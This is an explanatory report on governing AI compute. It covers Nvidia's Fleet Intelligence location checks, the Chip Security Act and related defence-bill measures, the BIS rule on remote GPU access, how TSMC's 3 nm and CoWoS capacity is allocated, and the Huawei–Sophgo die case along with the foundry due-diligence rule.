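
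Nvidia first made registration with Fleet Intelligence a requirement through its partner programme. On 6 November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that computing providers in the region had to register to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Providers could still decline to register and go without that status.

On 30 November Nvidia went further and said it would require neoclouds based outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Customers would use it to verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. Nvidia also promised to keep checking customers' sites in person after delivery.

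As Voltgrid News points out, Nvidia did not announce a start date, list the GPU models covered, or say what would happen to an operator that refused. It also did not say whether BIS would receive data outside its audits. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. It has not published the size of its whole fleet, but 100,000 is only about half a per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips, from all makers, counted by Epoch AI.

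Nvidia can impose the condition because neoclouds need its next shipment. Many of their customers have code that runs only on CUDA, so few neoclouds could replace Nvidia's chips with another company's. Supply has also been short enough for Nvidia to choose among buyers. The software is free, so agreeing costs them little. Since November, exporters have needed a US licence to send advanced chips to several Southeast Asian countries, so a buyer who can show where its GPUs are may hope for quicker approval. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a Malaysian hub, said his company would adopt the tool if promising to do so helped customers get GPUs. He also worried that the new rules would slow down honest buyers and end up "vilifying an entire region".

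This kind of power works best on companies that want to buy again. A neocloud with all the GPUs it needs has less to lose by refusing, and a smuggler who bought through an intermediary has no relationship with Nvidia to protect. The arrangement also gives Nvidia detailed information about how busy its customers' machines are, and Nvidia rents out GPUs itself and has invested in some neoclouds that compete with the others.

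Nvidia had political reasons to act when it did. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, notes that Bloomberg's reporters saw the programme as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was about to face Congress over reports that the company's most advanced chips had reached China. Because the requirement is company policy, Nvidia can relax it once the pressure passes, which is one argument for putting location checks into law.

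### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up draft dated 15 July 2025, directs the Secretary of Commerce to require location verification for covered chips before they are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The requirement would start within a year of the Act becoming law. The draft gives four options.

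- Someone carries out periodic audits or inventories at the site that the government approved for the chips.
- A company with its headquarters in the United States periodically certifies that it can account for all the chips. The Secretary must first determine that the company or its subsidiaries keep continuous, secure control of them.
- The chip's location is checked against a trusted landmark server by the delay method, using software or firmware.
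- The Secretary accepts another mechanism that can verify location "with significant confidence".

Export licence holders would also have to tell BIS promptly about credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to a different user or had been tampered with. The Secretary could verify the ownership and location of exported chips and keep a record of each one's location and current user. This record would resemble the chain of custody that researchers have proposed for AI treaties, although it would cover only exported chips.

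The draft doesn't direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, a geofence (a mechanism that disables a chip outside a permitted area) or any location hardware on the chip. But it doesn't forbid them, and the Secretary could require enhanced mechanisms later, after an assessment. It also doesn't direct the Secretary to apply its requirements to factories such as TSMC's, unless they also design the chips. Edits visible in the draft soften the original bill. They move the first deadline from 180 days to one year and require chips to be "secured by" a mechanism rather than "outfitted with" one, which leaves room for audits that add nothing to the chip. The edits also appear to delete workload verification (checks on what a chip computes) from the methods that the Commerce Department must study for later use.

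Another clause addresses the concern that tracked chips will lose sales to untracked ones. The Secretary would assess each year how foreign chips compete with American ones, and could respond by extending US export rules to foreign chips made with American technology. If that failed and foreign chips were undermining the Act's goals, the Secretary could waive any of the Act's requirements after giving Congress seven days' notice. The Secretary could therefore drop the location requirement without a vote in Congress if, for example, Huawei began exporting large numbers of competitive accelerators.

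The chip industry's main trade body opposed the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the Act, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia representatives had reacted differently in private technical discussions. He said their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put that view in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview and adds that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

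Foster's account is second-hand and comes from a supporter of the bill. Nvidia's conduct is better evidence, because about two weeks after the interview the company announced that it would require location checks from a whole class of customers. The association's claim that tracking is infeasible is also hard to reconcile with the July 2025 draft, which would let an exporter comply through ordinary site audits. Its claim that the technology is untested is stronger, because Fleet Intelligence has run mainly for customers who chose it to manage their own equipment. The software's performance there is poor evidence of how well it would work against an owner who wanted to hide chips.

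### The defence bill

The Chip Security Act is one of three chip bills that supporters want to attach to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The most contested of the three is the AI Overwatch Act. It would bar sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It also includes language on Chinese companies that use chips in overseas data centres. The third bill, the MATCH Act, concerns chipmaking equipment.

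The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced versions of all three, and in July 2026 they went into a package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article on the website of Senator Jim Banks, the AI Overwatch Act's leading Republican supporter, reported that the package shortened the ban on Blackwell sales from two years to 18 months. It also reported that Senate Democrats had just voted against opening debate on the defence bill because of its cost and the war with Iran.

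On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last important approval by backing the measures. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), described this as his first signal of support. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills, and Bloomberg expected the text of the package within days, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Also on 3 December, Huang acknowledged to Scott's committee that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

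As of 5 December 2026, none of the three bills is law. Faisal describes a Chip Security Act that would require "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which fits the choice of methods in the July 2025 draft, but negotiators may have changed the details. The agreement of both chambers' leaders and the defence bill's record make passage likely. However, the companies have won this kind of fight more often than they have lost it. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, lobbied to strip a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from that year's defence bill.

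### Renting chips from abroad

A Chinese company that can't import a GPU may be able to rent one in another country and train a model on it over the internet. The GPU passes every location check because it stays where the exporter said it would be. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes this as a loophole and reports suspicions that Megaspeed International, a data-centre company with an office in Singapore, sold such access to Chinese companies.

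The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to close the loophole on 19 November 2026. Under its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they are going to a data centre that will provide a significant volume of computing power to certain customers. These customers are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't avoid the requirement by not asking questions. BIS will judge applications case by case.

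If a data centre imports chips lawfully and later starts selling significant compute to such companies, its owner or operator, or whoever makes the transfer, must get a licence. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get one or "face future export restrictions". Operators, chip exporters and foreign foundries must investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence for any export of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt from this part if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The rule also tightens the checks that foundries must make on chip designers. It formally repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system but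 never came into force in practice.

The law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" compute as a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. TPP is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800 and the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

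This is a low threshold by the standards of frontier AI. At full speed, 760 H100s would need about five months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. They would also draw less than a tenth of the power at which satellites can reliably detect a data centre. BIS will therefore have to use customer records to find most breaches. Splitting the chips among several sites doesn't avoid the rule, because the rule counts the combined capacity of data centres that are networked to work as one.

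Fleet Intelligence is little help with this rule. The agent's telemetry may show that a group of GPUs has been busy for weeks, but not whose program they were running or who ultimately owns the customer. The exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, is even harder to police because it depends on the kind of program. An operator claiming it would have to rely on contracts and its customer's statements. Researchers have proposed on-chip mechanisms that could check workloads, but these are not ready for this use.

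The rule is also less legally secure than a statute. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about earlier data-centre deals contestable, and BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027. Nvidia is applying the rule worldwide and supports a law that would give BIS explicit authority for it.

### TPUs, Trainium and American data centres

The Chip Security Act and the remote-access rule both define the hardware they cover by export-control class, without naming Nvidia. The July 2025 draft of the Act covers chips and computers in certain classes of the US export-control list, chiefly 3A090 for chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. The remote-access rule uses the same two classes but excludes high-bandwidth memory. Class 3A090 depends on performance, and since 2023 its main threshold has been a TPP of 4,800. Google's TPUv7 has a TPP of about 37,000 and Amazon's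 Trainium2 about 10,000, so the Act and the rule both cover exported TPUs and Trainium chips, as well as AMD's accelerators.

Export rules would still apply to Google if it kept its chips instead of selling them, because sending a TPU to its own data centre in Singapore counts as an export or re-export. Vertical integration removes the sale from the public record, but the shipment remains. The remote-access rule also applies to Google and Amazon when they rent out chips, because the exemption for American companies covers only the licences for the five named countries. Renting about 325 TPUv7 chips to Chinese-owned companies would reach the threshold.

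Regulators would receive weaker evidence, however. Under the Act's certification option, an American company that keeps control of its chips abroad could confirm from time to time that it can account for them. This suits hyperscalers such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft well, because the Secretary could verify their statements but might not, whereas a foreign neocloud with Nvidia GPUs would have to submit to an audit or a location check. The difference is defensible if the aim is to stop smuggling, because a hyperscaler has little to gain by diverting its own chips. But regulators who used the certificate to find out how much compute a frontier developer has would be relying on the developer's honesty.

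TPUs and Trainium don't seem to have a public equivalent of Fleet Intelligence. Google and Amazon have had little need for one because they have kept most of their chips in data centres they run. That is changing for Google, which now sells TPUs to several other firms. If one of these customers installed TPUs abroad, checking the chips' location would require a site audit or new software from Google, because Nvidia's attestation works only with Nvidia's keys.

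The larger gap is inside the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do much of their training. The Act and the remote-access rule are export controls, so they do not cover chips that stay in the country. Nvidia requires Fleet Intelligence only for non-US neoclouds, so it remains optional for hyperscalers and for American neoclouds, even at their foreign sites. The US government would need a domestic reporting requirement, like the one in President Biden's revoked order, to know where the country's largest clusters are.

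Foster plans to go beyond location checks. He told MIT Technology Review that in the new year he would introduce a bill requiring a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and that a system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. Such a bill could turn Nvidia's software from a source of information into a way to deny compute, and if it applied domestically, it could also cover American clusters. It would also be much harder to extend to Google's and Amazon's chips, because each company would have to write the licence check for hardware that it designs, owns and uses itself.

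## The queue for TSMC's factories, 2024 to 2026

Google and Amazon can write their own software, but they depend on TSMC to make their chips, as Nvidia does. TSMC has been short of capacity for AI chips since 2023, so a company that wants to train frontier models on its own chip has to get a place in TSMC's queue.

### Three inputs for every accelerator

The logic die is the part of an accelerator that does the arithmetic. TSMC prints dozens of logic dies on each wafer, a silicon disc 300 mm across, and then cuts them apart. It names its manufacturing processes after lengths, such as 5 nm and 3 nm. These lengths no longer match the size of any part of the circuit, but a lower number means denser circuits that use less power. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs use a process from the 5 nm family that TSMC markets as 4 nm.

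In CoWoS packaging, TSMC places the logic dies and the memory side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with much finer wiring than a circuit board, and mounts the interposer on a base. If this step fails, TSMC has to scrap the dies and memory it has already attached.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes up roughly three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*.

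A chip designer needs these inputs in fixed proportions. If it has plenty of wafers but too little packaging, it will have dies it can't use.

### How designers secure a place

A customer who dislikes the wait for TSMC's factories can't simply take the same design to another foundry. Learning TSMC's process, making test chips and preparing for volume production takes about five years, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in July 2026 in *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Designers finalise most chips one to three years in advance, according to TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026).

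TSMC plans its capacity from the forecasts of its customers and of their own customers, who are mainly cloud companies. It makes its own estimate instead of building to the total of those forecasts. Wei said he believes each customer, but "all the truth together is not a truth", because every chief executive is aggressive about growth. TSMC also checks whether data centres will be ready for its chips, so that the chips don't end up in storage. By October it was sending teams to check construction and power supplies at American data centres, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report on that month's earnings call. A regulator trying to find out where new compute is going would want much the same information.

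Customers also commit money early. Nvidia has paid deposits and premiums for capacity, and it buys components well before it needs them. In January 2026 it held $21.4 billion of inventory, including $3.8 billion of raw materials. Epoch AI believes much of the raw materials was HBM. TSMC's managers didn't discuss prepayments in their April and July earnings calls, so it is hard to know how far an early payment moves a customer up the queue.

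A company that designs chips only for itself can order them through a design partner. Broadcom places the orders for Google's TPUs and pools them with orders for other customers' custom chips. JP Morgan estimated that Broadcom used 96,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, while Epoch AI attributed 81,000 to Google and thinks part of the gap could be chips for other companies, such as Meta. Pooling should help a designer whose own orders are too small or irregular to get much attention from TSMC. However, a regulator reading TSMC's order book might see Broadcom's name and need Broadcom's records to find the chips' final owner.

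### Who used the capacity in 2025

No company publishes its share of the three inputs, so Epoch AI compared estimates of supply and use. For logic wafers, it started with TSMC's revenue from 3 nm wafers, which was about $8 billion in the last quarter of 2025. At a typical price of $20,000 per wafer, that is 400,000 wafers. TSMC has about 90% of the world's advanced capacity, so Epoch AI put world output at about 445,000.

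TSMC doesn't disclose its CoWoS capacity, so Epoch AI interpolated linearly between analysts' year-end figures, which rose from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month in 2024 to 65,000–75,000 in 2025. For HBM, it estimated the size of the world market by dividing the revenue of SK Hynix and Micron by their market shares, then checked the result against Micron's estimate of $35 billion for 2025.

Epoch AI estimated use by converting each designer's revenue into a number of chips, multiplying by the dies, packaging and memory in each chip, and allowing for defects. It also added chips that Nvidia and AMD had made but not yet sold.

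A chip sold in April contains parts made in earlier months, so the quarterly model dates wafers ten weeks before the sale, and packaging and memory eight weeks before. Many inputs, including wafer prices and defect rates, are uncertain, so Epoch AI gave each one a range, repeatedly drew random values from the ranges, and reported the median result.

Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together accounted for over 90% of packaging (CoWoS) and memory (HBM), but about 12% of logic dies. The shares in its more detailed quarterly model are slightly lower, at 87%, 90% and 10%. The table shows the quarterly model's breakdown of packaging and memory. Amazon's CoWoS share is the total minus the other three designers' shares.

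| Designer | Share of CoWoS, 2025 | Share of HBM by value, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 59% | 69% |
| Google | 13% | 8% |
| AMD | 9% | 7% |
| Amazon | about 7% | 6% |

The estimates rest on many guesses. Companies report revenue for whole divisions, so Epoch AI assumed how much came from each chip. It took die sizes, defect rates and the number of packages per wafer from public specifications and analysts, since TSMC and the designers don't disclose them. It also left out any stock of parts held for Google and Amazon, which probably makes its estimates of their shares too low.

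Some outside checks support the model. Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20 chips after the US government restricted their export in 2025. At Epoch AI's estimated cost per chip, that sum equals 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which matches separate reports. JP Morgan's figure for Nvidia's CoWoS use in 2024 is within 3% of Epoch AI's. The difference between the inputs is also too large for errors in the estimates to explain. Even if Epoch AI had underestimated the designers' use of logic dies by half, other chips would still have taken three-quarters of the supply.

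The main shortage also shifted from CoWoS to HBM during the period. The four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the next. TSMC then expanded that capacity quickly, and their share fell to about 85% for the rest of 2025. Their share of HBM rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97% by the last quarter of 2025, partly because Nvidia's newer chips carry much more memory. The B300, a late Blackwell model, has 288 GB, compared with 80 GB in the H100.

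This kind of accounting can reveal buyers that nobody was tracking. In the last quarter of 2024, Epoch AI couldn't assign 36% of the world's HBM, worth about $2.65 billion, to the four designers. Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling HBM before US export controls took effect at the end of December, and SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped them about 7 million stacks in that month alone. In the next quarter the unexplained share fell to 15%. Epoch AI warns that a single quarter's remainder can also contain unused capacity and errors in the model, so a regulator could treat it as a reason to investigate but not as proof of untracked buyers.

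### From wafers to H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's formulas can also convert an order at TSMC into computing power. Suppose Nvidia orders 10,000 wafers on the 4 nm process to make its B200, a Blackwell GPU with two logic dies of about 800 mm² each. Epoch AI allows for a 3 mm margin at the edge of the wafer, which leaves room for about 60 dies per wafer. It estimates that 50% to 85% of advanced dies work. At 65%, the order produces 390,000 working dies, enough for 195,000 GPUs.

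Each GPU also needs eight stacks of HBM. Epoch AI gives a stack a footprint of 11 by 11 mm, so two dies and eight stacks cover almost 2,600 mm². The gaps between them bring the interposer to roughly 53 mm square, and about 16 fit on a wafer. The designer therefore needs about 12,200 CoWoS wafers, more than the number of logic wafers it started with.

Epoch AI estimates that 95% to 99% of packages succeed in the older version of CoWoS, and fewer in the more complex version that Blackwell uses. If 90% succeed, the designer ends up with about 175,000 GPUs. A B200 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so the order is equivalent to about 400,000 H100s. With the other assumptions unchanged, the total would be about 310,000 if 50% of the dies were good and about 530,000 if 85% were.

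The order would have used about 5% of a month's world output of 5 nm-family wafers at the end of 2025, but about a sixth of a month's CoWoS packaging capacity. So AI designers could exhaust the packaging supply while using little of the supply of logic wafers.

At full speed, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over a day. It needs only about 2,500 logic wafers and 3,000 CoWoS wafers, a small order by TSMC's standards. A regulator who looked only for unusually large wafer orders could miss this one, although it would be easier to notice among the few customers for CoWoS.

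### The shortage spreads to 3 nm

In 2026 logic wafers became scarce as well. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's newest TPUs, Amazon's Trainium3 and AMD's MI350X all use TSMC's 3 nm process, and their production grew at about the same time. According to TrendForce, most high-end phone and PC processors hadn't yet moved to 2 nm, so they needed capacity on the same production lines.

The Decoder reported that SemiAnalysis expected AI to account for just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These figures aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's 10% to 12%, which also covered the 5 nm family, but the change is still large. Epoch AI thought that Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers in 2025 than the four AI designers combined.

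The process grew from 25% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the first quarter of 2026 to 33% in the third, according to the company's accounts. *TSMC’s 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers* (Sohail, 2026) reported output of up to 175,000 wafers a month by June, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of about 133,000 a month at the end of 2025. This still did not meet demand. When an analyst asked in July whether demand for the most advanced wafers exceeded supply by more than 30% to 50%, Wei gave no number but called the gap "very big".

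Rising memory prices have weakened demand for phones, so phone makers have given up some of their capacity at TSMC, which can give those wafers to AI designers. SemiAnalysis calculated that a quarter of the 3 nm wafers for smartphones would make about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more TPUv7 chips.

Epoch AI's estimates of each designer's share stop at the end of 2025, and news from 2026 indicates only the direction of change. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September, citing supply-chain sources, that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced capacity and that Amazon's chip subsidiary Annapurna had gained 3 nm wafers as it sent more designs to production. Morgan Stanley expects AMD's share of CoWoS to rise in 2027 and Nvidia's to fall because AI agents need more general-purpose processors (Yang, 2026, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS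 share and trim Nvidia's allocation*).

The shortage of 3 nm wafers makes oversight easier in one way. If AI takes 86% of 3 nm output in 2027, a large 3 nm order from any company other than a phone maker will be a strong sign of AI chip production, which was not the case in 2025.

### How fast TSMC can expand

TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches its target. In April 2026 it made an exception for 3 nm and announced three more factories (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). By October it had added a fourth. A new factory in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, should start volume production in the first half of 2027, and one in Arizona in the third quarter. One in Japan and a second new one in Tainan should follow in 2028. Meanwhile, TSMC is converting 5 nm equipment to make 3 nm wafers.

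More money wouldn't let TSMC expand much faster. Wei said that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. TSMC raised its 2026 investment budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion, after spending $101 billion over the previous three years. It is building 13 factories for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next several years, and its planned investment in Arizona now totals $265 billion.

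Packaging capacity is growing faster. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a summary of Taiwanese reporting, says that TSMC plans to double its CoWoS capacity from an estimated 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 by 2028. The analyst forecasts that Epoch AI used were lower, at 90,000 to 110,000 for the end of 2026. TrendForce expects the packaging shortage to ease slightly by 2027. Wei was less optimistic about relief for the market as a whole, saying demand would be very strong until 2029 or 2030.

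At the rate in the B200 example, 260,000 CoWoS wafers a month would be enough for about 8.6 million H100-equivalents a month, or about 100 million a year. Other shortages could keep actual production far lower, and future chips will have different proportions. But if production comes anywhere near that level, within a few years most of the world's compute will come from chips that have not yet been made, which are the only ones a foundry can control.

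### Second sources

Designers can already buy some packaging from companies other than TSMC. The American company Amkor and Taiwan's SPIL, which package and test chips for others, have taken some of the orders that TSMC can't fill. Intel offers a technology called EMIB, which connects neighbouring dies through small silicon bridges embedded in the package's base, rather than through a large interposer under the whole package.

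TSMC has been happy to lose this packaging work. Wei told analysts in July that a lack of packaging was limiting his customers' growth, and that he hoped Intel's technology would succeed. TSMC earns most of its money from wafers, and customers who can't get their dies packaged have no reason to buy more. A designer that uses Intel for packaging can still depend on TSMC for its dies.

Alternatives for the dies themselves are weaker. TrendForce says that Samsung and Intel are behind TSMC in 3 nm production for other companies, so designers have one main supplier for now. Samsung does have some AI business. An analyst on TSMC's April call noted that Samsung makes Nvidia's LPU, a chip from a business that Nvidia acquired. Wei replied that TSMC was already working with customers on the next generation of the chip. SMIC, China's largest foundry, supplies Chinese designers.

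The most ambitious alternative is Terafab, Elon Musk's plan for a new chip factory. In October TSMC disclosed that it was discussing whether it could use some of Terafab's capacity. Wei insisted that TSMC would have to run any factory involved, so a project meant to avoid TSMC's queue could end up adding to TSMC's capacity.

Oversight is harder when other companies package TSMC's dies. TSMC may know how many dies it shipped but not how many became working accelerators or how much HBM went into them. A regulator who wanted a full count would also need records from Intel, Amkor, SPIL and the memory makers. A second source for the dies themselves would complicate oversight more, because a designer could then avoid TSMC altogether.

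### Does TSMC choose the winners?

For a newcomer, getting capacity at TSMC can be harder than designing the chip. A team that finishes a 3 nm accelerator in late 2026 is competing for capacity with companies that have been placing orders for years, and SemiAnalysis expects supply to fall short of demand for at least two years. The newcomer can design for an older process, order through a partner such as Broadcom, or adapt its design for Samsung. Otherwise it has to rent chips from a company that already has a place in the queue, and its own design goes unused. Custom accelerators have made Google and Amazon less dependent on Nvidia, but both companies still depend on TSMC.

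In April Wei promised that TSMC does "not pick-and-choose or play favorites among our customers". There is some reason to believe him. TSMC designs no accelerators that compete with its customers' products, and he said in July that it doesn't invest, as Nvidia does, in the companies that buy from those customers. It would gain little from Nvidia beating Google, or the reverse, and could lose a lot of business if designers stopped trusting it with their plans.

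But TSMC charges less than its customers would pay, so it can't allocate its capacity by price alone and has to decide which customers wait. In the B200 example, the wafers and packaging cost about $390 million at Epoch AI's prices, or about $2,200 per finished GPU. Nvidia sells each GPU for tens of thousands of dollars, so it could afford to pay much more for an earlier place in the queue. Wei said that TSMC won't suddenly multiply its prices by four or five, because its customers couldn't survive that.

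Wei came close to saying so in July, when he described working with customers to divide wafers between general-purpose processors, GPUs and custom accelerators. TSMC also decides which forecasts to believe. A company with a record of large orders and data centres under construction will look more credible than a start-up with a good design and a promise of funding, so this method can favour Nvidia even if nobody at TSMC prefers it.

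Customers' own decisions also strongly affect how much capacity they get. TrendForce credits Nvidia with noticing the shortage early and reserving wafers, CoWoS capacity and HBM before its rivals. Google and other large companies secured some critical components late, and the resulting shortages limited their growth. Nvidia and Google both had plenty of money, so the difference came from how early they committed it. Amazon's recent gain in 3 nm capacity likewise followed an increase in the number of chips it sent to production.

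On this evidence, TSMC mostly serves customers who commit early and in volume, rather than choosing which companies it wants to lead AI, but the effect on a latecomer is much the same. TSMC's discretion may also be growing. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reported that people in the supply chain heard TSMC assert its bargaining power more openly in October's earnings call than before.

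A government could use TSMC's discretion over its queue, because TSMC can delay an order without breaking any promise to treat its customers equally if the law requires the delay. TSMC's existing checks would be only a starting point. They are good at catching customers who exaggerate their demand, but they can miss customers who hide the chips' real destination, as Huawei's acquisition of TSMC-made dies showed.

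## Huawei's TSMC-made dies and the US foundry rule

In October 2024, the Canadian chip-analysis firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, a Huawei AI accelerator, and found a logic die made by TSMC. US export rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. The US government responded with a rule that makes foundries check the designer or the packaging of nearly every advanced chip they produce.

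### Three million dies

The United States put Huawei on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, in 2019. A year later it barred Huawei from getting chips that rely on American technology or software (Fortune, 2024). The ban covers TSMC's factories in Taiwan because they use American equipment. TSMC says it ended all shipments to Huawei in mid-September 2020 (Taiwan News).

The Japan Times (2025) carried a Reuters report that the die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. In a letter to the Commerce Department, John Moolenaar (2026), chair of the House Select Committee on China, wrote that Sophgo had ordered the wafers as if they were for its own products. He cites SemiAnalysis's estimate that the wafers were worth about $500 million, and says Huawei obtained the dies in 2023 and 2024. TelecomLead's *TSMC faces $1 bn+ U.S. penalty over chip linked to Huawei*, which also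 summarises Reuters, puts the number of matching dies at nearly 3 million.

The two estimates are consistent. If TSMC charged about $10,000 for a 7 nm wafer, $500 million would have bought 50,000 wafers. Each wafer fits about 80 dies of roughly 665 mm², so 3 million good dies would mean that three-quarters of the dies worked, which is plausible for a process TSMC had run for years. An Ascend 910B contains one such die and performs about a third as many operations per second as an H100. Huawei could therefore have gained the equivalent of about a million H100s, if it found enough high-bandwidth memory and lost few chips in packaging.

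Huawei denied ever bringing the 910B to market, according to heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*. Sophgo said it had given TSMC evidence that it had "nothing to do with the Huawei investigation". The public record doesn't show how the dies got from Sophgo to Huawei. The US Commerce Department nevertheless acted on the match, adding Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

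TSMC's failure to notice is partly understandable, because a foundry can't tell from a design who originally developed it or who will use the chip (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*). But the die had tens of billions of transistors, which made it expensive to develop, and the customer was a little-known company affiliated with a maker of bitcoin-mining hardware. The same article reports that TSMC became much more cautious afterwards and in 2025 cut off PowerAIR, a Singapore company, after an internal investigation.

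TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo after the discovery. In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending Chinese customers any chips of 7 nm or below that could be used for AI, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025).

Any penalty for TSMC is still unsettled. Reuters reported in April 2025 that the company might pay $1 billion or more to close the investigation. American rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions, which comes to $1 billion on transactions of $500 million. Other companies have paid much smaller shares of the transaction value. The hard drive maker Seagate paid $300 million in 2023 over shipments to Huawei worth more than $1.1 billion, and Bosch agreed to pay $36 million over sales worth $72 million (Morales, 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in 'illicit'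 sales*). At those rates, TSMC would owe between about $140 million and $250 million.

A penalty case usually begins when the department sends the company a letter listing the alleged violations and proposing a fine. The company then has 30 days to respond. In his letter of August 2026, Moolenaar still called the $1 billion penalty "potential", and the department doesn't appear to have announced one since. Even the full amount would be less than 2% of what TSMC plans to invest in 2026, and TSMC has more to fear from losing American equipment or customers.

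### What a foundry must presume

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its foundry due-diligence rule on 16 January 2025 and required foundries to comply from 31 January. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why the earlier guidance had failed. That guidance told foundries to suspect any product that combined more than 50 billion transistors with high-bandwidth memory. BIS concluded that chips with fewer transistors could still exceed the performance limit in the export rules. A customer could also order modest dies and have another company package them into a powerful accelerator. Contracts might forbid even a careful foundry to examine a customer's design files, and performance is hard to judge from those files anyway.

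BIS therefore based the new rule on the manufacturing process and the number of transistors, which are easier to check than performance. A foundry must presume that any logic die it makes on a 16 nm, 14 nm or more advanced process is a controlled AI chip for data centres. Under the original rule, it needed a licence to send the die anywhere in the world, unless it could rebut the presumption in one of three ways.

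- The US government has approved or authorised the company that designed the chip.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and confirms that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An outside packaging company that the US government has approved confirms the same count.

The limit rises in later years for chips without high-bandwidth memory. A foundry estimates a package's transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors its process fits into a square millimetre, then adding up the dies. TSMC's 7 nm process fits about 90 million per square millimetre, so a package reaches the limit with about 330 mm² of silicon. On a 3 nm process it takes less than half that area, which is still more than most phone processors use.

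BIS initially approved 33 chip designers, including Nvidia and AMD; Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Tesla, which design AI chips mainly for their own use; and Broadcom and Marvell, which help other companies design chips. The 24 approved packagers include TSMC, Samsung, Intel and Amkor. Applicants for either list must have a record of complying with export controls and be able to prevent misuse and diversion of computing resources. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country can't apply.

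Authorised status is a temporary alternative for designers that BIS hasn't yet approved. The designer must be headquartered in Taiwan or in a country in one of two groups, made up mostly of American allies and members of export-control agreements. It can't have a Chinese parent company, and it must provide information for the foundry to pass on to BIS.

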